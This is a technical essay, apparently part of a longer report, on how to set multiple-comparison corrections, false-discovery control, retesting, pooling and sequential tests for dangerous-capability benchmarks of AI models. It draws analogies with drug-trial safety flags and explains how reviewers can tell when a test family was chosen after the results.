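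The argument fails when several tests trigger the same response. Suppose three 200-question benchmarks measure one danger, and a warning on any of them triggers the same safeguards. The prior probability that the model is dangerous is 10%, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. With a single benchmark, the best warning level is 110 correct answers. With three independent benchmarks, the best level rises to 116 or 117 if a dangerous model scores 60% on all of them, because a danger that one benchmark misses will probably show up on another. A Bonferroni correction for three tests also gives 116. If a dangerous model scores 60% on only one benchmark and 50% on the others, the best level is 113. So weighing the two mistakes can justify a correction within a threat-model family even when it doesn't justify one across dangers.

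The harm from false alarms also isn't additive if the first one causes nearly all of it. When any warning halts the whole release, a second false alarm adds little harm, so the expected harm depends on the family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false alarm) rather than on the number of false alarms.

Suppose twelve independent tests can each halt the release. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous in exactly one respect, with a true score of 60% on that test. Otherwise, its true score is exactly at the threshold on every test. The tests have a 46% chance of halting the release of a harmless model without a correction, and a 5% chance with Bonferroni. Skipping the correction is now the better choice only if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a mistaken halt.

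The case for a family-wise limit is much stronger here than when the decisions are separate. A developer could reasonably adopt one if it would lose months of work to a halt and the tests concern moderate harms. For help with biological weapons, a ratio of 11 is not obviously high, and the developer would do better to change the policy so that one unconfirmed warning doesn't stop everything.

### How drug regulators treat safety flags

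Drug regulators face a similar problem, because a clinical trial may compare dozens of laboratory values and side effects between groups. EMEA's 2002 paper calls an adjustment for multiplicity "counterproductive" when many tests are used to flag possible risks. It also says that p-values have very limited value for adverse effects, and that a substantial difference is a cause for concern if the effect is serious enough, whatever the p-value.

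ICH E9 is less categorical. It is an international guideline on statistics for clinical trials, also published by the FDA, the American drug regulator. It accepts p-values as a flagging device and says adjustments are appropriate for quantifying the Type I error, but adds that the Type II error "is usually of more concern". It also warns readers to be careful with unadjusted significant results. The two documents are compatible if an analyst uses the adjustment to estimate how many flags are due to chance and still follows up on all of them.

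The same guideline supports setting error rates case by case. It usually limits Type I errors to 5% and sets Type II errors at 10% to 20%, but it allows the choice of alpha to depend on the prior plausibility of the hypothesis and the desired impact of the results. The 42% chance of a miss after a twelve-test correction would be far above the usual Type II range. Under the guideline, stopping a trial early because a drug works also generally takes more evidence than stopping it because of a safety concern.

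The European rule may change. A draft of a new guideline kept the word "counterproductive", according to Benda's (2017) slides, *Regulatory Issues with Multiplicity in Drug Approval and Current Controversies*, which give his personal views as a statistician at Germany's drug regulator. EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) listed the revision as still ongoing at the end of 2025 and planned a workshop on multiplicity for 2026.

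The analogy with AI works best for warnings that lead to more testing. In both fields, analysts look for many possible harms, expect some findings to be due to chance, and can check them before doing anything drastic.

Leaving tests uncorrected works less well when a test supports a claim. EMEA wants companies to treat a safety measure like an effectiveness measure if it plays a part in approval or labelling, unless the result points towards harm. A drug company that wants to advertise fewer side effects therefore has to meet the same standard as for effectiveness, but a regulator worried about more side effects doesn't. By analogy, a developer may leave warning tests uncorrected, but not tests it uses to claim that its model is safe.

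Drug approval also has protections that AI releases lack. As Benda explains, a company has to prove that a drug works, with strict control of false positives, before regulators weigh its benefits against its risks. That requirement keeps many drugs off the market regardless of their safety flags. AI models don't have to pass a comparable test of benefit before release. Regulators also judge a drug's safety flags, using knowledge of how the drug acts in the body, while an AI developer usually judges its own model's flags. Doctors can stop prescribing a harmful drug, but a developer can't take back published weights or instructions that someone has already copied. These differences make a miss worse for AI and strengthen the case for leaving warning tests uncorrected.

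A safety flag in a drug trial, however, reflects something that happened to patients, such as abnormal liver tests. A high score on a virology benchmark shows only that a model can answer questions, and people might never use the model to cause harm. A larger share of AI warnings may therefore be false alarms in the sense that no harm follows, which p-values don't measure.

### The damage false alarms do

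EFPIA, the European trade association for drug companies, objected to the European draft. Its *Submission of comments on Guideline on multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2017) argues that false safety alarms matter too, because they can make a drug look worse than it is and even affect its approval. EFPIA's members have an obvious interest in fewer alarms, but the point is correct, since patients lose if a useful drug never reaches them.

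EFPIA accepts that limiting the chance of any false alarm may be too strict. It proposes limiting only the expected share of warnings that are false (the false discovery rate), as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does. In the invented suite of twelve evaluations, that procedure would give five warnings at the 5% level, three for biology and two for cyber. No correction would give seven, and Holm with the whole report as one family would give two. The compromise is reasonable for a long list of minor flags. Its drawback for grave dangers is that a warning in one area can still depend on results in another.

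The most obvious effect of a false alarm on an AI developer is delay. Rerunning a benchmark with new questions may take days, but a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices takes eight weeks, plus time to analyse the data. Safeguards can also burden people who have done nothing wrong, such as vaccine researchers blocked by a filter for dangerous biology. If the warning was false, they lose useful help for no gain in safety. But the developer can usually reverse its decision to delay or add safeguards once it has better evidence.

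The most serious objection to uncorrected tests is that people stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false. Imagine 10,000 uses of the 200-question benchmark, with a prior of 1% and harmless models right at the threshold:

| Correction | Real warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 495 | 15% |
| 12 tests | 58 | 41 | 58% |

Without a correction, staff would investigate more than five false alarms for every real danger. They might reasonably start to assume that the next warning is false. If that led them to dismiss more than about 35% of the real warnings, they would act on fewer dangers than they would with the corrected test, even though the uncorrected test has higher power.

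The strength of this objection depends on the prior. With a prior of 10%, two-thirds of uncorrected warnings would be real, and staff would have little reason to ignore them. At 1%, the risk that staff will ignore warnings is serious enough that a developer should record what happened after each one, including who dismissed it and why. If staff dismiss warnings without checking them, the developer will catch fewer dangers than the test's calculated power implies.

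## Choose a design that loses less power and fix it in writing

A developer that doesn't correct its warning tests for multiple comparisons needs another way to separate false alarms from real warnings, and the simplest is to test again. Other designs reduce the number of comparisons, divide alpha unequally among the tests or share information between tests, but each can hide a danger in a different way.

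### Screen first, then confirm on fresh questions

In a screen-and-confirm design, the developer runs every test without a correction, treats each flag as provisional, and retests only the flagged evaluations, using new questions. In the invented suite of twelve evaluations, seven have p-values at or below 0.05, so the developer would retest those seven at a threshold of 0.05/7 (0.0071) instead of 0.05/12 (0.0042).

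The other five tests don't count toward the correction because any luck that produced the flags doesn't affect the results on new questions. Whatever happened in the first round, the chance that at least one of the seven retests gives a false alarm is at most 7 × 0.05/7, or 5%.

This saves less than one might expect when there are many flags. On the 200-question benchmark, a model with a true score of 60% has an 89% chance of a flag and then a 65% chance of confirmation on 200 new questions. The chance of both is 58%, the same as with a single round and a correction for twelve tests. To confirm 95% of real flags, the developer needs longer retests:

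| Tests flagged | New questions per retest | Questions in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 | 2,666 |
| 2 | 319 | 3,038 |
| 4 | 372 | 3,888 |
| 7 | 413 | 5,291 |

Each of these plans detects the model 84% of the time. A single round with a Bonferroni correction would need 328 questions per benchmark for the same power, or 3,936 in all. So retesting uses fewer questions if the screen flags up to four tests, and more if it flags seven.

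The level of 0.0071 is also stricter than a 5% family-wise limit requires, because a false alarm has to be significant in both rounds. If the developer retests at an uncorrected 5% level, each harmless result has at most a 0.25% chance of passing both, and the chance of any false alarm among twelve is at most 3%. Power with 200 new questions is then 79%. Dividing 5% by seven makes sense if the developer doesn't trust its first round, perhaps because it tuned its prompts on those questions.

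Precautions should start at the first flag and stay in force during the retest. Otherwise the developer is unprotected until the retest ends. If the retest fails to confirm the flag, that is not evidence that the model is safe, so the developer should require the model to pass a clearance test on the new questions before lifting the precautions.

New questions also don't correct a flaw that both rounds share, such as a faulty AI grader. Arawjo shows that significance tests run directly on an AI grader's scores can give far too many false positives. On rating scales, the risk of false positives peaks when the grader's agreement with humans is between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, a range researchers call "almost perfect". Humans should therefore grade at least a random sample of the retest.

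### One summary score for each danger

A developer can also reduce the number of comparisons by naming one primary score per danger. Suppose the five biology benchmarks have 200 questions each and the developer chooses their average. Biology then has a single comparison, based on 1,000 questions, and needs no correction. Whether this helps depends on where the danger lies:

| True scores | Warning from the average | Warning from any of five tests with Bonferroni |
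|---|---|---|
| 55% on all five | 94% | 63% |
| 65% on one, 45% on the rest | 1% | 98% |

In the second row, the true average is 49%, so the summary is working as designed when it gives no warning. That result may be right if an attacker needs all five skills, but it is badly wrong if the benchmark with the high score measures the one step that stops most attackers today. The developer should choose a summary that matches its account of how the harm would happen, and should still use the five separate scores as a screen.

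The developer also has to fix the weights used to average scores across subjects. In *HiBayES*, a paper from AISI, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and it scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Counting every question equally gives an average of about 78%, while counting the two subjects equally gives 65.5%. A threshold of 70% falls between these averages, so the choice of weights would decide whether the model crossed it.

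### A fixed order or unequal shares of alpha

In a fixed-order design, the developer ranks the tests in advance, runs each at the full 5% significance level and stops at the first one that gives no warning. A false alarm is possible only if the first test that should give no warning gives one, because otherwise the procedure stops there. The family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm, is therefore at most 5%.

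The order of the tests matters a great deal. All seven results below 0.05 would count if the developer had happened to rank the twelve tests from the smallest p-value to the largest, but none would if it had started with the biology test whose p-value is 0.240. This is a poor design for separate dangers because, with biology first, a model that is harmless in biology would never trigger a warning about hacking.

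Testing in a fixed order works well for several thresholds on one test. Suppose a developer sets an alert at 50%, a second level at 55% and a critical level at 60%, and a model answers 125 of 200 questions correctly. The p-values are below 0.001, about 0.02 and about 0.26, so the score is significantly above the first two levels but not the third. Each comparison uses the full 5% significance level, and the stopping rule doesn't reduce power, because a model can't be above 55% without being above 50%.

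Alternatively, the developer can give the gravest danger more of the alpha, because the union bound only requires the levels to add up to 5%. If the five biology tests share 4% and the other seven share 1%, each biology test gets a level of 0.008, nearly double the equal share, and each of the others gets 0.0014. For a model with a true score of 60% on a 200-question benchmark, power rises from 58% to 67% in biology and falls to 44% elsewhere. In the invented suite, the biology result of 0.003 would still be the only warning. Weighting is worth it if the developer is confident about which danger is gravest. Otherwise, it can take power away from the tests that need it most.

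### Limit the share of false flags

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) formally defined this rate as the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of rejections and V is the number of those that are false. The ratio is counted as zero when there are no rejections.

To keep it at or below 5% with m tests, the developer sorts the p-values and compares the one in position i with i × 0.05/m. It then finds the last p-value that is at or below its level, and flags that test and every test before it:

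| Position | p-value | Danger | Benjamini–Hochberg level | Holm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | Biology | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.0044 | Cyber | 0.0083 | 0.0045 |
| 3 | 0.011 | Biology | 0.0125 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | 0.012 | Cyber | 0.0167 | 0.0056 |
| 5 | 0.020 | Biology | 0.0208 | 0.0063 |
| 6 | 0.030 | Cyber | 0.0250 | 0.0071 |
| 7 | 0.045 | Autonomy | 0.0292 | 0.0083 |

The last p-value to meet its level is 0.020, so the procedure flags five tests. It typically flags more tests than Bonferroni and fewer than no correction. In *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) report results for a child-development programme at eight sites, with seven significant effects without a correction, six with this procedure and five with Bonferroni.

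The 5% is an average over many suites, not the chance that each of the five flags is false. With five flags, the share that are false must be zero, 20%, 40% or more, so it can't be 5% in this particular set. If the model is harmless in every respect, any flag is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The original proof assumes independent tests, though later work covers some kinds of dependence.

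Benjamini and Hochberg's own medical example shows the attraction and the weakness of their procedure. A trial of two treatments for heart attacks compared 15 outcomes, and the p-value for deaths was 0.0095. The Bonferroni threshold was 0.0033, so only three results were significant, for allergic reactions and two aspects of bleeding. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, the result for deaths was also significant, because the threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.0133. Without the three stronger results, the same p-value for deaths would not have been significant.

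A suite has the same weakness, and a developer could exploit it. Suppose the cyber result has a p-value of 0.030. Adding eight old benchmarks that every frontier model passes, each with a p-value of 0.0001, would raise the level for the cyber result to 0.035 and turn it into a flag. An extra warning does little harm, but in a suite of clearance tests, adding tests for eight dangers that nobody took seriously could help clear the model of a serious one in the same way.

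The procedure is better suited to the screening round of a very large suite because, as Benjamini and Hochberg point out, too many false leads burden the confirmatory phase. With 500 subtasks exactly at their thresholds, an uncorrected screen would produce about 25 false leads. With twelve tests, the developer can follow up every flag.

### Let the tests inform one another

Luettgau and colleagues propose a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates all the scores together. It assumes that the true scores on related tests come from a common distribution, and learns the centre and spread of that distribution from the data. It then moves each test's estimate towards the group average, which statisticians call partial pooling or shrinkage. In the simplest version, which Gelman and colleagues set out, the estimate is:

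(y/σ² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here y is the test's own score, σ is the typical chance error in that score, μ is the group average and τ is the spread of the true scores. The noisier a score is, the further it moves towards the average.

A hierarchical model pulls a lucky score back towards the rest, so it produces fewer false alarms without an explicit correction. Gelman and colleagues simulated eight schools whose coaching programmes had slightly different effects and compared the schools in pairs. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, while the hierarchical model found one in 5%. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement, developers can add models and benchmarks without any statistical adjustment.

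Hierarchical Bayesian models don't always control the family-wise error rate. Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, analysed 201,600 simulated datasets and found that even slightly unequal group sizes could push that rate above alpha when pooling was weak or moderate. Benchmarks in AI suites rarely have equal numbers of questions, and the four in one of AISI's examples range from 257 to 3,498. Ogle and colleagues also found that stronger pooling made the models miss more real differences.

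For dangerous capabilities, that second finding matters more. Suppose a model scores 63% on one biology benchmark of 100 questions and 45% on each of four others. The average is 48.6% and the chance error is about five points. Treating the average as known, the estimate for the high score depends on the assumed spread:

| Spread of true scores | Estimate | Probability that the true score is above 50% |
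|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 51.5% | 75% |
| 5 points | 55.8% | 95% |
| 10 points | 60.1% | 99% |
| No pooling | 63.0% | Over 99% |

If the benchmark measures a skill that the other four don't, the 63% may be real and shrinking it a mistake. Five tests give little information about the spread, so the analyst's prior has a large influence. In AISI's example with coding and reasoning, the prior has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 points near a score of 50%. The thousands of questions per subject in that example outweighed the prior, but 100 would not. Another example in the paper has only ten attempts per task and uses a prior five times as wide for differences between tasks.

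Pooling can also raise a low score. If this benchmark scored 45% and the other four scored 58%, a spread of five points would put its pooled estimate just above 50%.

A developer can reduce this problem by pooling only within a danger, using a distribution with heavier tails so that extreme scores move less, and publishing the unpooled scores alongside. It should also be careful with the paper's rule for equivalence. The rule treats two models as performing equally if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies inside the wider one. A model that solved 5 of 10 tasks has an interval from about 23% to 77%, so it would count as equivalent to almost any precisely measured model in that range. Small samples therefore make a finding of equivalence more likely, just as they make a non-significant p-value more likely.

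The method is most useful for agent tasks that are too expensive to repeat often. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that the method's estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than a resampling method's. Stability is weak evidence of accuracy, though, since a heavily pooled estimate is stable partly because it gives less weight to each test's own result. A stronger advantage is that the method gives a probability that the true score is above the threshold, which a developer can weigh against the harms of a miss and a false alarm.

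### Snapshots and repeated looks

Developers test snapshots throughout training and often look at results while the answers are still coming in. If a developer checks a growing set of answers at five evenly spaced points and warns whenever a result is significant at the 5% level, the false-alarm rate is about 13%. If it instead tests five snapshots once each on separate questions, and every snapshot is at the threshold, the rate is 23%.

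Alpha spending divides the 5% among the planned tests in advance. How it is divided affects the final snapshot, usually the one that the developer will release. These figures are for a true score of 60% on 200 questions:

| Plan for five snapshots | Level for the last one | Power for the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining alpha each time | 0.0016 | 45% |
| Equal shares | 0.01 | 70% |
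| Half reserved for the last | 0.025 | 81% |

Reserving half is best if the developer knows how many snapshots there will be. If training runs longer than planned, no alpha is left for a sixth snapshot. Halving never uses up all the alpha, but the later snapshots, which are usually the most capable, get the weakest tests.

Some tests stay valid however often the developer checks the results. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses one based on betting. In a simple version, the analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each question, bets 20% of the current total at even odds that the model will answer correctly. A correct answer multiplies the total by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. The analyst can warn as soon as the total reaches $20. If the true score is 50% or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance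 that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality.

After 100 questions, 62 correct answers would bring the total to about $17, so the analyst would continue. With 63 it would be about $25, enough for a warning. An ordinary test planned for exactly 100 questions needs only 59, because it doesn't let the analyst stop at any time. If the true score is 60%, the betting test gives a warning after about 150 questions on average. It has about a 75% chance of giving a warning within 200 questions, compared with 89% for the ordinary test, and about a 90% chance within 300.

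Zhou and colleagues' guarantee covers each update separately, so the chance of a false alarm still grows as more snapshots are tested. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that evidence of this kind remains valid when multiplied across successive rounds. The analyst could therefore carry the total over from one snapshot to the next and keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But harmless snapshots use up the money. One with a true score of 50% typically leaves $0.13 after 100 questions, and a dangerous successor at 60% would then need about 250 questions instead of 150. One at 40% would leave less than a cent. The analyst can avoid this by setting aside 20 cents for each of five snapshots. Each would then have to multiply its stake by 100 to raise an alarm, which takes about 230 questions at a true score of 60%.

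Zhou and colleagues also show how to count tests that contribute to one decision. They use four one-sided tests to decide whether an update made a model better or worse by more than a set tolerance, or neither. Each test has to reach 2/α, or $40. This corrects for two tests rather than four because, whatever the true change, only two of the hypotheses could lead to a wrong decision if falsely rejected.

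Red teaming needs this flexibility even more, because testers choose each prompt after seeing the previous answer and stop when they like. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to tests with no fixed rule for choosing prompts or stopping.

### The plan

All these designs depend on choices that a developer could make after seeing the scores, so it should write them down before testing. The plan can be short. For the five biology benchmarks, it might read:

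| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to add safeguards against help with known biological weapons |
| Null hypothesis | The true score is 50% or less (a warning test) |
| Every comparison | Five benchmarks of 200 questions, on the final snapshot, with one prompt and set of tools chosen on other questions |
| Family | These five, because any one can trigger the safeguards |
| Alpha and its reason | 5% per benchmark, because the prior is 10%, a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, and the danger may appear on only one benchmark |
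| Correction | None at the screen; retests use 400 new questions each, at 0.05 divided by the number flagged |
| Power at the smallest effect of concern | For a true score of 60%: 89% at the screen, at least 95% at the retest, about 85% for both |
| Action on a flag | Add safeguards at once; raise the risk classification if any retest confirms; lift the safeguards only if every retested score is 183 or lower out of 400 |

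If a retest neither confirms the flag nor clears the model, the safeguards stay. The plan should also cover what happens if a test breaks or someone thinks of a new one. A sensible rule would let an unplanned test add a warning without enlarging the family, so it never makes another warning harder to trigger.

A developer may not want to publish a detailed plan for testing whether a model can help make weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a secure register with restricted access, and that independent reviewers check the methods before any data is collected. The register would give the plan a date that the developer can't change.

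### Signs that the family came after the results

Without a dated plan, an outside reviewer has to look for indirect evidence of when the family was chosen. One sign of a late choice is a family that contains exactly the comparisons the report highlights. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) states that it fixed its family of eight highlighted comparisons after the results were available. Seven remained significant under Holm, all with adjusted p-values below 0.01. The weakest of these could have had a raw p-value of almost 0.005, and it might then have lost significance in a family of 17 or more. Because the paper discloses the selection, readers can take this into account.

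Another warning sign is a grouping that nobody would have chosen without seeing the data. Gelman and colleagues discuss a study that reported more daughters among "very attractive" parents, with a p-value of 0.015. The study compared the top category of a five-point scale with the other four combined. Gelman and colleagues count 20 equally natural comparisons, given the other ways to split the scale and the several survey waves. Correcting for 20 comparisons would lower the Bonferroni level to 0.0025. In a system card, the equivalent might be a score for only the hardest third of the tasks, with no explanation for that cutoff.

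A reviewer should also compare the report with the developer's previous one. If a danger had its own family of tests last time and now shares one with three other dangers, the developer should explain why, especially if a warning disappeared as a result. Tests that appear in the methods but not in the results are also suspicious. It is suspicious too if the developer applies a correction to warnings but not to its safety claims, when any one of several tests would have been enough to support those claims.

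Reviewers can check much more if the developer publishes raw and adjusted p-values together. Under Bonferroni, dividing the adjusted value by the raw one gives the number of tests in the family. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, 0.392 divided by 0.0025 is about 157, which matches the stated 156 tests within rounding. With all the raw values, a reader can also apply a different family or method, as with the twelve invented results. Adjusted values alone don't allow this, because Holm often gives several tests the same adjusted value. Few AI evaluations come close to this standard. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

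The plan states in advance which p-value, corrected or uncorrected, triggers the action. This addresses the usual objection to reporting both, which is that each side will quote whichever it prefers, as happened with OpenAI's biology trial. The other p-value is reported so that readers can see how much depended on the correction. A result that is significant only before correction should be described that way.
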